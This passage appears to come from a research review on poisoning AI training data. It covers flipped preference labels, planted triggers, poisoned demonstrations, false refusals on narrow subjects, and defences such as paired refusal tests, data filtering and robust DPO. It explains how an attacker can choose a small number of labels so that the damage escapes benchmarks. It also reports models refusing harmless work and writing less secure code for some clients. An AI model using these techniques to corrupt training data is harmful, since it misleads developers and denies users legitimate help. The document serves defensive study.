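Souly and colleagues' result may not carry over to every subject, because they used trigger phrases. Honest data almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so adding more honest data adds almost no counterexamples. But a dataset a hundred times larger will usually contain far more properly answered questions about a real subject such as law. A fixed number of bad examples is therefore more likely to cause refusals of harmless questions about a small company or an obscure chemical than about law in general.

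In Al Mamun and colleagues' main scenario, the attacker trains an adapter and publishes it for others to use. The attacker therefore controls all the training data, including the clean part, and how long training lasts. In the main experiment, the model went through the data 100 times. A vendor who supplies part of a frontier developer's data controls neither the rest of the data nor the length of training, and the developer may go through the data only a few times.

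But one supplier may still provide much of the relevant data. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in Olmo 3's recipe, makes up about 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples. That is more than twice the share that made the smaller models refuse requests about a narrow subject. Whoever assembles such a dataset would also find it easy to justify including refusals, because the developer wants them.

Frontier models also go through several stages of training, and later stages can weaken the effects of earlier ones. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the examples, it refused 26% to 27% of requests about the Democratic Party or men, and 19% to 20% of those about gamers or lawyers. It refused far less often than before this training, but these rates are still a serious fault.

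Experiments with other attacks give mixed results on how well preference training removes planted behaviour. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that it almost eliminated a behaviour planted during fine-tuning, unless an attacker had also poisoned the preference data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training weakened an attack on a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Neither experiment involved false refusals. Later training would probably remove a false refusal most reliably if it included good answers on the targeted subject, but a developer who does not know the subject could include them only by luck or by covering a great many subjects.

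The results for safety filters probably apply to real products better than those for chatbots do. Filters are often fairly small, and a developer who wants to block a new jailbreak quickly may retrain one on only a few thousand examples. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic's safeguards use the framework they attacked, although their tests were on Llama Guard. Customers would soon complain if a company's filter blocked nearly every question about law, but the company might not find out for months if the filter blocked only questions about one small competitor.

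## How badly does false data damage systems that copy behaviour or learn from preferences?

A false refusal in fine-tuning data shows a language model exactly what to write. Systems that infer a goal, copy actions or learn from comparisons use false data less directly, so the damage is harder to predict. In some experiments, changing 0.5% of the data did serious harm, while other attacks changed a quarter of it or more. Most of the experiments tested a planted behaviour or the loss of a real prohibition, so they provide only indirect evidence about false prohibitions.

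### Inferring the wrong goal

Alipanah and Pant (2025), in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, tested how inverse reinforcement learning performs when some demonstrators want the software to infer the wrong reward function. They used cliff-walking, a standard toy problem in which an agent has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The 1,000 demonstrations combined an expert's trips with an adversary's.

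The adversary's trips earned as little real reward as possible while still resembling the expert's. Alipanah and Pant required the average features of the squares the adversary visited to be within a set distance, ε, of the expert's average.

When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the trained agent's average return (its total reward per trip) dropped by about 10 units. In the usual version of this problem, each step subtracts 1 unit and a fall subtracts 100. If Alipanah and Pant used those values, the drop equals about ten extra steps per trip, or one extra fall every ten trips.

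The loss grew almost in proportion to the share of malicious demonstrations and to ε. An adversary with a small ε, who had to stay very close to the expert, did little damage even with a large share. This is because the method fits a reward function that reproduces the average features of all the demonstrations, and an adversary who supplies a share δ of them can move that average by at most δ × ε. The limit is therefore the same for an adversary with 10% of the data and an ε of 1 as for one with 20% and an ε of 0.5.

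In the earlier hospital example, honest couriers went from the pharmacy to the outpatient building through the loading dock on 70.5% of trips and along the corridor on 25.9%. If a supplier provides 10% of the recordings, all of them along the corridor, the dock's share falls to 63.5% and the corridor's rises to 33.3%. The software would estimate the dock's advantage at about 0.64 points instead of 1, and a robot that always takes the route rated best would still go through the dock. The supplier would need to provide about 31% of the recordings to make the corridor look better. At that point the robot would stop using the dock altogether, just as it would if the dock were closed.

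This would be weaker than a ban, because the robot would still use the dock if something blocked the corridor. Alipanah and Pant measured lost reward, not whether the agent had begun to avoid safe squares, so their result is little evidence of how easily an adversary could create even this weaker kind of false prohibition.

### Copying without a rule

Behaviour cloning estimates how likely a demonstrator is to take each action, without inferring a reward function or a list of prohibitions. At the junction outside the pharmacy, a cloned courier robot estimates how likely a courier would be to turn towards the dock, the corridor or the ring road. If every recorded courier turned towards the corridor, the estimate for the dock would be close to zero. The robot would never turn towards the dock, as if it were forbidden, but would have learned no explicit rule against it.

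An engineer would have trouble finding the problem, because the robot's estimates look the same whether a turn is forbidden, pointless or missing from the recordings. The engineer would have to know that the dock was useful and notice that the robot never went there.

Honest recordings help in proportion to their number. If the robot always takes the most likely turn, the supplier again needs about 31% of the recordings, enough for the corridor trips to outnumber the dock trips. If the robot instead picks turns at random, weighted by its estimated probabilities, it will still use the dock sometimes. A robot that has copied avoidance of the dock can also fail to avoid it in an unfamiliar situation. If a spill blocks the corridor and no recording shows a spill, the robot might do anything, including driving through the dock. That would be dangerous if the prohibition was real, but harmless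 if it was false.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested a different kind of manipulation. They trained systems to drive a simulated racing car by copying another program's driving. Each system saw images of the track and chose between five actions, such as braking or accelerating. The researchers added a small red square to the corner of some images in which the demonstrator accelerated, but left all the recorded actions unchanged.

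They altered 5% of the accelerating images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The trained car then accelerated 96% of the time when the red square was in view, compared with 31% without poisoning. Without the square, it drove about as well as a car trained on clean data, with an average reward of 839 instead of 841, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the problem.

The harm depended on timing. When the square appeared at 100 random moments, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795. When it appeared at moments when the car would almost certainly have taken a different action, the average fell to about −4,700. A small change in behaviour can be very harmful when only one action is safe, which is often where prohibitions matter most.

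This was a backdoor attack on a single task, and it taught the car to take an action rather than avoid one. Kalra and colleagues mention a car that accelerates at a red light, which would override a real prohibition, but they did not test that case.

### How flipped labels change a score

The standard equation for training a reward model on preference data, which Entezami and Naseh (2025) use in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

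P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B. If the scores are equal, people should prefer each output half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should prefer it 73% of the time, and if two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In this invented example, a developer has 20,000 comparisons, 200 of which pair a good answer to a question about back pain with a refusal. Honest labellers prefer the answer in 180 of the 200, so it scores ln(180/20), or about 2.20, points higher than the refusal. An attacker then flips some of the 180 labels that favour the answer.

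| Labels flipped | Share of the whole dataset | Comparisons the answer wins | Answer's score minus refusal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 180 of 200 | +2.20 |
| 40 | 0.2% | 140 of 200 | +0.85 |
| 80 | 0.4% | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.6% | 60 of 200 | −0.85 |

Refusing begins to score higher than answering once 81 labels are flipped. Those labels are about 40% of the comparisons on back pain but only 0.4% of the dataset.

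Random flips are much less efficient. An attacker who flipped labels at random among the 200 would need more than 100 flips, because some would turn a win for the refusal into a win for the answer. Getting the same result for back pain would take more than 10,000 random flips across the whole dataset.

What a real reward model learns about one subject affects how it scores answers on others. If it has learned from hundreds of other medical questions that good answers beat refusals, this would partly protect the answer about back pain from the flipped labels. Those labels might also lower the scores of answers on related subjects, such as neck pain.

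### Flipping, adding and withholding comparisons

Each flip takes a win from the answer and gives it to the refusal, so it changes the margin between them by two. To put the refusal ahead, an attacker who can only add comparisons would need 161 new ones in which the refusal wins. An attacker who can only withhold comparisons would need to remove 161 of the answer's 180 wins. That would leave 39 genuine comparisons, of which the refusal won 20 and the answer 19.

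Different people can make these changes. A labeller can flip labels by misreporting preferences, a dataset's publisher can add comparisons, and a vendor who supplies the whole set can do all three. The makers of training software could also tamper with the data. Entezami and Naseh describe a compromised toolkit that finds a customer's preference data on a chosen subject and flips the labels. The customer's own copy of the data could remain correct.

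*Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attack that adds new comparisons to preference data. A language model wrote the winning replies, which resembled the preferred ones but also mentioned a chosen entity, such as a company, in a positive or negative way. The aim was to make a model talk about that entity, which is roughly the opposite of teaching it a prohibition.

An attacker can also leave every label correct and change the content being compared, so checking only whether the better answer won would not reveal the attack. *DPOison-VL* (2026) did this to four models that handle images and text, by altering training images in ways that people cannot see. The attack had a high success rate with small amounts of altered data, and the models still behaved normally on clean inputs.

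### From a score to a refusal

A model does not necessarily refuse as soon as refusing scores higher. When developers train a language model to score well, they usually also penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The strength of this penalty is called β. If training works perfectly, the result is

odds of answering after training = odds before × exp[(r(answer) − r(refusal)) / β]

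Suppose the model originally answered the back-pain question 99% of the time and refused the other 1%, and the attacker has flipped 120 labels. With a β of 0.5, the model would still answer about 95% of the time, but with a β of 0.1 it would answer only about 2% of the time. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) also found in experiments that a lower β made models easier to poison when they were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that skips the separate reward model. Going through the data more times during training made them easier to poison too.

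A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it very often. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models were trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Before training, they favoured the planted answer in 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs. Training raised those rates to 98.7% and 99.6%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts, the planted behaviour appeared in only 30% and 7% of cases.

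The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, and does not directly make the higher-ranked answer likely. A model could learn that refusing is better than one particular answer about back pain, and still give other answers. That example is a guess about the effect of false prohibitions, because the experiment planted an opinion tied to a trigger and did not involve refusals. The poisoned data also raised the models' scores on an ordinary benchmark, which could make a developer more willing to use them.

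### Experiments on weakening a real prohibition

Several experiments have used flipped labels to make a model less safe. Entezami and Naseh flipped all the labels on hate speech, and the accuracy of two small reward models fell, from 65.7% to 59.1% in one and from 66.7% to 63.4% in the other. They report that the attack also steered language models towards unwanted behaviour on that subject.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did more damage with fewer flipped labels because they chose them carefully. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons about safety, then used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They picked out 32 features related to safety and flipped the labels of the comparisons in which these features most strongly favoured the safe answer.

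Pathmanathan and colleagues used about 42,500 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They first trained a model on the clean data, then flipped the comparisons in which that model most strongly favoured the right answer. In most of their tests, they also added a trigger to the poisoned prompts, so that the model trained on this data would be harmful only when a prompt contained the trigger.

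| Experiment | Labels flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 1-billion-parameter reward model | None | Safety score of 92.3 |
| | 0.5%, chosen | 83.1 |
| | 5%, chosen | 71.8 |
| | 5%, random | 92.8 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, Llama 2 7B with a trigger | 0.5%, chosen | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 |
| | 0.5%, random | 2.3 |
| | 4%, random | 3.4 |
| | 4%, chosen | 4.2 |

In both experiments, falsifying a carefully chosen 0.5% of the labels (about 510 for Shi and colleagues and 212 for Pathmanathan and colleagues) did at least as much harm as falsifying several per cent at random. In Shi and colleagues' test, flipping a chosen 5% of labels cut the safety score by more than 20 points but slightly raised the score for ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only general quality would have seen an improvement.

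The attack was much harder without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, even when they chose which ones to flip, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. A supplier could hardly hide that many flipped labels from a client who checked a sample.

These experiments are direct evidence that false preference data can weaken a real prohibition, but they don't show how easily the same methods could create a false one. Although the equation is the same for both cases, a model with safety training may be easier to push towards refusing than away from it.

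### Why estimates of the amount differ

Other research seems to suggest that an attacker needs a lot of false data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) mathematically analysed an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset to make the trained model adopt a complete target behaviour. They found that the number of added comparisons that would be enough grows roughly in proportion to the size of the existing dataset.

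Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe this as the number an attacker needs. But Nika and colleagues proved only that it is sufficient, so a cleverer attack might manage with less. For DPO they also proved a minimum, which has roughly this form:

added comparisons needed ≥ C − n

C is larger when the target behaviour is further from the model's original behaviour, and n is the number of comparisons already in the dataset. If n is larger than C, the minimum is below zero and rules nothing out. The proof therefore gives no assurance to a developer with a large dataset.

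The attacker has to add more comparisons when the developer has more honest data on the same subject. In the back-pain example, if the developer had 2,000 honest comparisons instead of 200, with the same 90% majority, the attacker would have to add 1,601 instead of 161. As with the spam filter, more honest data on other subjects would make little difference. Nika and colleagues' result allows for existing data that point away from the attacker's target. They note that if the existing data already lead to the target, the attacker need not add any.

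Yang and colleagues studied flips instead of additions. In the back-pain example, training stops changing the scores when the predicted number of wins for the answer equals the recorded number. Each flip lowers the recorded number by one, whatever the scores are, so an attacker can calculate in advance that 80 flips will make the scores equal. Yang and colleagues prove a more general version for DPO in a simplified kind of model, where each flip pushes training in a fixed direction by a fixed amount. An attacker can therefore look for a small set of flips that together produce the desired change.

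They tested two ways of searching for such a set on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 7 flips among 50 comparisons in one test and 10 among 401 in another. In the smaller test, both methods found exactly the right seven, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The model trained on the altered data ended up about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the model trained on clean data.

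However, Yang and colleagues had created each target by flipping that number of labels, so they knew that a small set of flips could reach it. Their experiments show that an attacker can find such a set when one exists, but not that a few flips can produce any behaviour the attacker wants. They also prove conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same calculation to build a defence.

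The two sets of results are consistent because the attackers have different goals and abilities. An attacker who wants to replace a model's whole behaviour, or whose changes are random, has to outweigh a large part of the honest data. An attacker who wants to change one kind of answer, and can choose which relevant labels to alter, has to outweigh only the honest data about that answer. In the back-pain example, 81 chosen flips produce the same score as more than 10,000 random flips in the same dataset.

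*PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on preference learning, examined the effect of the amount of false data more systematically. Abbas and colleagues summarise its finding as a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect on the model. If so, the damage grows smoothly, and there is no obvious threshold below which a developer can ignore false labels.

A real supplier would probably choose labels less effectively than the experimenters did. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a model trained on the clean data to find the most influential comparisons, and these differed between models. The top 0.5% for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22%. A supplier who did not know which model the client was training could not rely on this method.

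But a vendor who wanted to block one narrow subject might not need it, because anyone can find the comparisons about back pain by reading them. The subject would also work somewhat like a trigger, since its presence in a request would lead the model to refuse. The vendor might therefore need an amount of false data closer to the small figures in the table than to 25%. Al Mamun and colleagues' fine-tuning attack also needed the least data when its target was narrow. Making a model more cautious about everything would probably take a much larger share of false data.

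### Feedback from ordinary users

Users who rate a chatbot's answers have less control than a vendor, because they cannot write the answers themselves. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such users could still change what a model learns. A simulated attacker asked a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs up whenever it chose the false one. The researchers then trained the model on this feedback mixed with ordinary feedback. An earlier paper, *FDI* (2024), reported an attack on programming assistants through user feedback.

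In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the model chose the false claim on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In another test, Hillel and colleagues used false financial news. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned ratings.

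Like Souly and colleagues, they found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. They think ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and so do not cancel the false ones.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, the model went back to what it had known before. When half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false information in only 16% of its answers. The main tests used a method that learns from single ratings, but Hillel and colleagues also report figures for DPO of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers. They call these effects comparable, but the DPO effects look much smaller.

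Insecure programming was an exception. After training on 200 poisoned ratings in a set of 2,000, the model switched off a security check in 60% of its free-form solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already knows how to do than to replace a fact it has learned. If they are right, an organised group might spread refusals more easily than false facts, since models already know how to refuse, but the study did not test refusals.

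Users can also weaken a real prohibition without intending an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from real chat logs in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its rules. A developer who treated every sign of satisfaction as evidence of a good answer would train the model to break its rules again.

Some training methods do not use outside preferences. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt in group relative policy optimization, which scores a model's answers with a fixed rule. A program can easily check a sum or run a piece of code, but deciding whether to answer or refuse a medical question usually takes judgement, so developers will probably still need examples or preferences for many prohibitions.

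## Can false or missing prohibitions be detected, and can training resist them?

A tester who suspects a particular false prohibition can often confirm it with a few dozen questions, but finding one without a specific suspicion takes far more work. A missing prohibition is even harder to find, because the data contain no bad example to detect. Some training methods limit the harm from false examples, but each relies on an assumption that a determined data supplier could violate. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary errors or other attacks, so the evidence about planted or missing prohibitions is largely indirect.

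### Changing one name at a time

A paired test gives a model two requests that differ in a single detail, such as a company's name, and compares how often it refuses each. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for. They used 121 descriptions and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 attempts in all. When the client was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

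CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. In its written reasoning, the model often planned the program in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike suspects that DeepSeek trained the model to comply with Chinese law but could not confirm this. If DeepSeek wanted these refusals, the prohibition was not false, but a paired test still finds the difference in treatment.

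The model's code also differed in security, which a tester who counts only refusals would miss. The code was insecure in 19% of cases when the prompt described no client, and in 27.2% when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

The number of pairs a tester needs depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose a hospital suspects that its chatbot avoids questions about one drug company. For each pair, the tester asks the same question about that company and about a competitor. If the name made no difference, then when the chatbot refused only one question in a pair, it would be equally likely to be either one. The chance that the refused question would be about the suspected company in all of six such pairs is 1 in 64, so the tester might treat that result as a warning. The table assumes that the chatbot never refuses the questions about the competitor.

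| Share of questions about the company that the chatbot refuses | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of at least six refusals |
|---|---|
| 73% | 10 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 2% | About 395 |

The top row matches the refusal rate that Al Mamun and colleagues produced on a narrow subject by poisoning 0.2% of the training data. Ten questions aimed at that subject would probably have exposed the poisoning. The test is less sensitive if the chatbot also refuses some questions about the competitor. If it refuses 2% of those and 12% of the others, the tester needs roughly 100 pairs.

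The questions also have to differ from one another, and their wording can affect how often a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several models refused harmless tasks more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. In one task, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time with the least insistent wording. A tester should try several wordings, using the same one for both halves of each pair.

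A tester who doesn't suspect a particular name can check a long list of names, but has to guard against false alarms. With 1,000 names, a sensible standard might be 16 pairs that all go against the same name, which happens by chance once in 65,536 tries. At a refusal rate of 73%, about 24 pairs per name would usually be enough to meet that standard. That makes 24,000 pairs in total, which a computer can run quickly. But the test would still miss a name that wasn't on the list.

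A real difference in refusal rates doesn't prove that someone tampered with the data. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 harmful requests with a blank for the group under attack, then filled the blank with each of 41 groups. The three models they tested, all now old, refused requests attacking Mexicans more often than those attacking Americans, Canadians or French people. Khorramrouz and Levy regard this as an unintended bias. Their design is one of the few that can reveal a gap in a real prohibition, because it shows which groups the model fails to protect.

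### Why benchmarks miss a narrow ban

Developers already measure false refusals with standard sets of questions. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two of them, XSTest and the newer FalseReject. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. If a model refused one of the harmless prompts because it mentioned a company the model had wrongly learned not to discuss, the score would change by only 0.4 percentage points, and it would not change if no prompt mentioned that company.

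Larger sets can still miss rare subjects. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pools prompts from public refusal benchmarks, 5,914 of them harmless. A random set of that size would have about a 55% chance of missing a subject that comes up in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests. The paper also reports that current models do so well on the older false-refusal benchmarks that these have little left to measure.

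A common way to count refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can overcount or undercount them. According to the same paper, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a closer reading of the answers gave 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7.0% and the closer reading 11.5%, because the model refused in conversational language that the search missed.

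Requests to Opus 5 also go through a safety filter before they reach the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests and the model refused another 6.2%. A developer looking for poisoned data needs to know whether the filter or the model rejected a request, because the two are trained on different data.

A benchmark on a single subject covers that subject much better. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts and adds 15 prompts that a good model should refuse at least 95% of the time. These controls can reveal that a model has lost its prohibitions in biology generally, but 15 prompts are too few to reveal a gap about one organism.

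### Checking examples before training

A developer can also look for bad examples in the data. Nelson and colleagues' defence for spam filters discarded any message that made the filter do worse on trusted mail. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) does something similar for recorded behaviour, using a small set of demonstrations the developer knows to be honest.

Dasgupta divides each recording into parts, because an attacker may have altered only a few important moments. The software measures how much each part overlaps with the trusted recordings in situations and actions, and how far apart their paths lie when it matches the two in order. A classifier then accepts or rejects the part. The software still keeps a rejected part if it earns nearly as much reward as the trusted version, or more, because an honest demonstrator may have found a better way to do the task. In a simulated spacecraft-landing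 game, the method stopped altered demonstrations from making the learner worse.

This method could fail on prohibitions in two ways. A courier who always takes the corridor looks much like an honest courier who happened to take it, so the software would probably accept every recording that helps to plant a false ban on the loading dock. A trip straight through the isolation ward is fast, so if the reward counts only speed, the exception for rewarding behaviour would let that trip in, even though such an example could erase the real ban.

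To filter preference data, Shi and colleagues used the same 32 internal features they had used to help choose which labels to flip. They scored each comparison by how strongly those features favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, then removed the comparisons with the lowest scores. Removing 4% of the data raised the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model from 92.3 to 94.2, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more than 4% by score did not raise safety further, probably because it also discarded rare but useful examples.

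The data contained ordinary labelling errors but no planted ones. The method also needs a reward model trained on the suspect data, so a large enough attack might distort the features meant to expose it. The method is better suited to finding a weakened prohibition than a false one, because some of the features it counts as safe respond to refusals. A comparison in which a refusal is ranked above a good answer about back pain might therefore get a high score and stay in the data.

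*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) suggests an audit that compares a model's internal activity on prompts that differ only in the named group or company, then adjusts the suspect internal features to see whether refusals change. The paper also proposes planting a refusal gap for one group and checking whether the audit finds it. This would be close to a direct test of whether a false prohibition can be detected, but the paper does not report running it.

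### Turning preferences back into rules

Reading 20,000 comparisons is tedious, and no single one states a rule. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to summarise such a dataset as a short list of principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, a method in which developers write the principles and a model uses them to judge answers. The inverse method has five steps:

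1. A language model looks at individual comparisons and proposes principles that would explain each choice.
2. The software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the software counts how often the result matches the recorded choice.
5. The software discards principles that don't help and ranks the rest.

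To test whether this method could uncover unusual preferences, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a set of human judgements and extracted principles from 65 comparisons. With those principles, GPT-4o matched the reversed labels on about 66% of unseen comparisons, compared with 27% without them.

The method could well reveal that a dataset rewards refusals in general, but it would probably miss a narrow ban. By default, the last step discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data. In the back-pain example, only 200 of the 20,000 comparisons (1%) concern back pain, so this step would discard a principle about them. Sampling causes a similar problem. *PReMISE* (2026), which compares this method with several later ones, extracts rules from 1,000 comparisons per dataset. Such a sample would contain about ten comparisons on back pain, and the attacker would have flipped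 four of them. A developer could avoid both problems by sorting the data by subject and extracting rules for each subject separately.

Even a correct list of principles can be ambiguous. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model cast a separate vote based on each principle, and the majority decided the answer. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. They agreed on 73% of votes, compared with 81% when a model repeated the task.

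Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the lists by dropping weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones. Agreement between the two ways of applying a list rose to 78%. But their procedure also drops principles that apply to very few comparisons, so it could make a narrow ban even harder to detect.

Summaries of this kind can sometimes reveal a missing rule. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly a dataset favours traits such as politeness. It reports that votes from a general site for comparing chatbots, unlike the other datasets in the comparison, do not noticeably favour less harmful answers. A developer training only on those votes could see from this result that they would teach a model little about avoiding harm. But the developer has to think of the trait first, and measuring a trait as broad as harmfulness does not show whether one particular subject is missing.

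### Giving odd demonstrators less weight

A developer can choose a training method that limits the influence of unusual demonstrations instead of trying to find every bad one. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The developer says how many demonstrations are trustworthy, and the weights must add up to that number. The software then looks for the weights that make the demonstrators' behaviour as orderly as possible, on the theory that false demonstrations add disorder.

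In a small grid, the method gave a weight of zero to an adversarial demonstration and split the weight equally between two correct ones. Its accuracy was 83%, compared with 100% without the adversarial demonstration. In two standard control tasks, it kept its performance while ordinary behaviour cloning got worse. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method tested behaved roughly at random.

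The assumption about disorder fits poorly when a supplier plants a false prohibition. Honest couriers split their trips between the dock, the corridor and the ring road, while the supplier's couriers always take the corridor. This makes the supplier's recordings more orderly, so the method might give the honest ones less weight. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the developer to set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour. The software keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding a demonstrator can only narrow the set. If the limits are correct and the demonstrations cover enough situations, the method can recover the right goals even when no demonstrator is close to perfect.

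In the hospital example, the corridor route loses one point more than the dock route. If the developer allows for couriers choosing a route one point worse than the best, the corridor trips no longer suggest that the dock is bad. If the developer wrongly assumes that the supplier's couriers always choose the best route, the software will rule out the true goals. Kim and colleagues are concerned with imperfect demonstrators rather than dishonest ones, and a dishonest supplier has good reason to claim that its couriers are experts. A developer who allows for large errors by every demonstrator is safer from such claims but learns less from each demonstration.

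### Training that allows for flipped labels

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a version of DPO for a developer who knows only that an attacker has flipped at most K labels. In the simplified type of model they study, the effect of flipping a label depends only on how different the two answers are, so the method can calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. It then removes the K comparisons whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, whether or not they were actually flipped. Another version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

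Suppose there are N comparisons, and δ is the greatest effect that one flip could have among those that remain. At any point in training, the surviving flips can push the model off course by at most

K × δ / (N − K)

The full guarantee also includes the error caused by discarding good data. It limits how far the final model can be from one trained on clean data, provided that training stays within a certain range of the starting model.

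Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of which they had flipped. They measured the resulting model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Attack | Without trimming | Comparisons removed | Comparisons given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the labels with the most potential effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flips labels to reach a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

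In the second row, all three methods also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, because that worked better against this attack. The defence protected mostly against an attacker who chose the same comparisons that it removes. Trimming reduced the damage from the attacker with a specific target by only about 9%.

The defence removed 48,000 comparisons to allow for 48,000 flips. If there were fewer flips, losing good data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if the developer sets K too low, but setting it too high discards even more good data. The proofs don't cover full-sized language models, though there are early experiments with small models of a more complex kind.

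The guarantee would also be weak for a narrow subject, because it depends on how firmly the data determine the model's behaviour where the evidence is thinnest. Back pain would be such a subject if only 1% of comparisons concerned it. Trimming could also remove many of the comparisons that teach real prohibitions, since a refusal usually differs a great deal from a helpful answer.

Training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote is another way to get a certified bound, a mathematical limit on what a given amount of bad data can do. Suppose 100 models vote on a question about back pain, and 70 answer it while 30 refuse. Each example goes to only one model, so an attacker would have to add or delete at least 20 examples to force a tie. Unlike most defences, this one covers deletion. But each model gets only a hundredth of the data. If a developer had 256 safety examples,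 as Kim and Kim did in their refusal experiments, each model would get two or three. A supplier who controls hundreds of examples could also easily add or delete more than 20.

### How much rule-breaking to tolerate

Every method that tolerates false examples needs a limit on how many it tolerates. Suppose the software has 100 demonstrations of a task in which a shortcut would save time. It treats the shortcut as forbidden if at most a fraction e of the demonstrators took it.

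| Trips that took the shortcut, out of 100 | e = 0% | e = 5% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 8 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 20 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the shortcut in the row with three trips runs through the isolation ward and a saboteur recorded those trips, the software should forbid it, and a tolerance of 5% does so. If the shortcut runs through an open loading dock, the three trips may be the only honest ones, and the other 97 may come from a supplier who avoided the dock on purpose. A tolerance of 5% then creates a false prohibition. A tolerance of zero would correctly allow the dock, but it would also let one saboteur make the software allow the ward. The counts are the same in both cases, so no value of e works for both.

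How much of the data a supplier must provide depends on e and on how often honest people take the shortcut. If honest couriers would use the dock on 70.5% of trips, the supplier must provide about 93 of the 100 demonstrations to bring dock use across the whole set down to 5%. For a route that honest couriers use on only 12% of trips, the supplier must provide about 59, or only 17 if the developer raises e to 10%.

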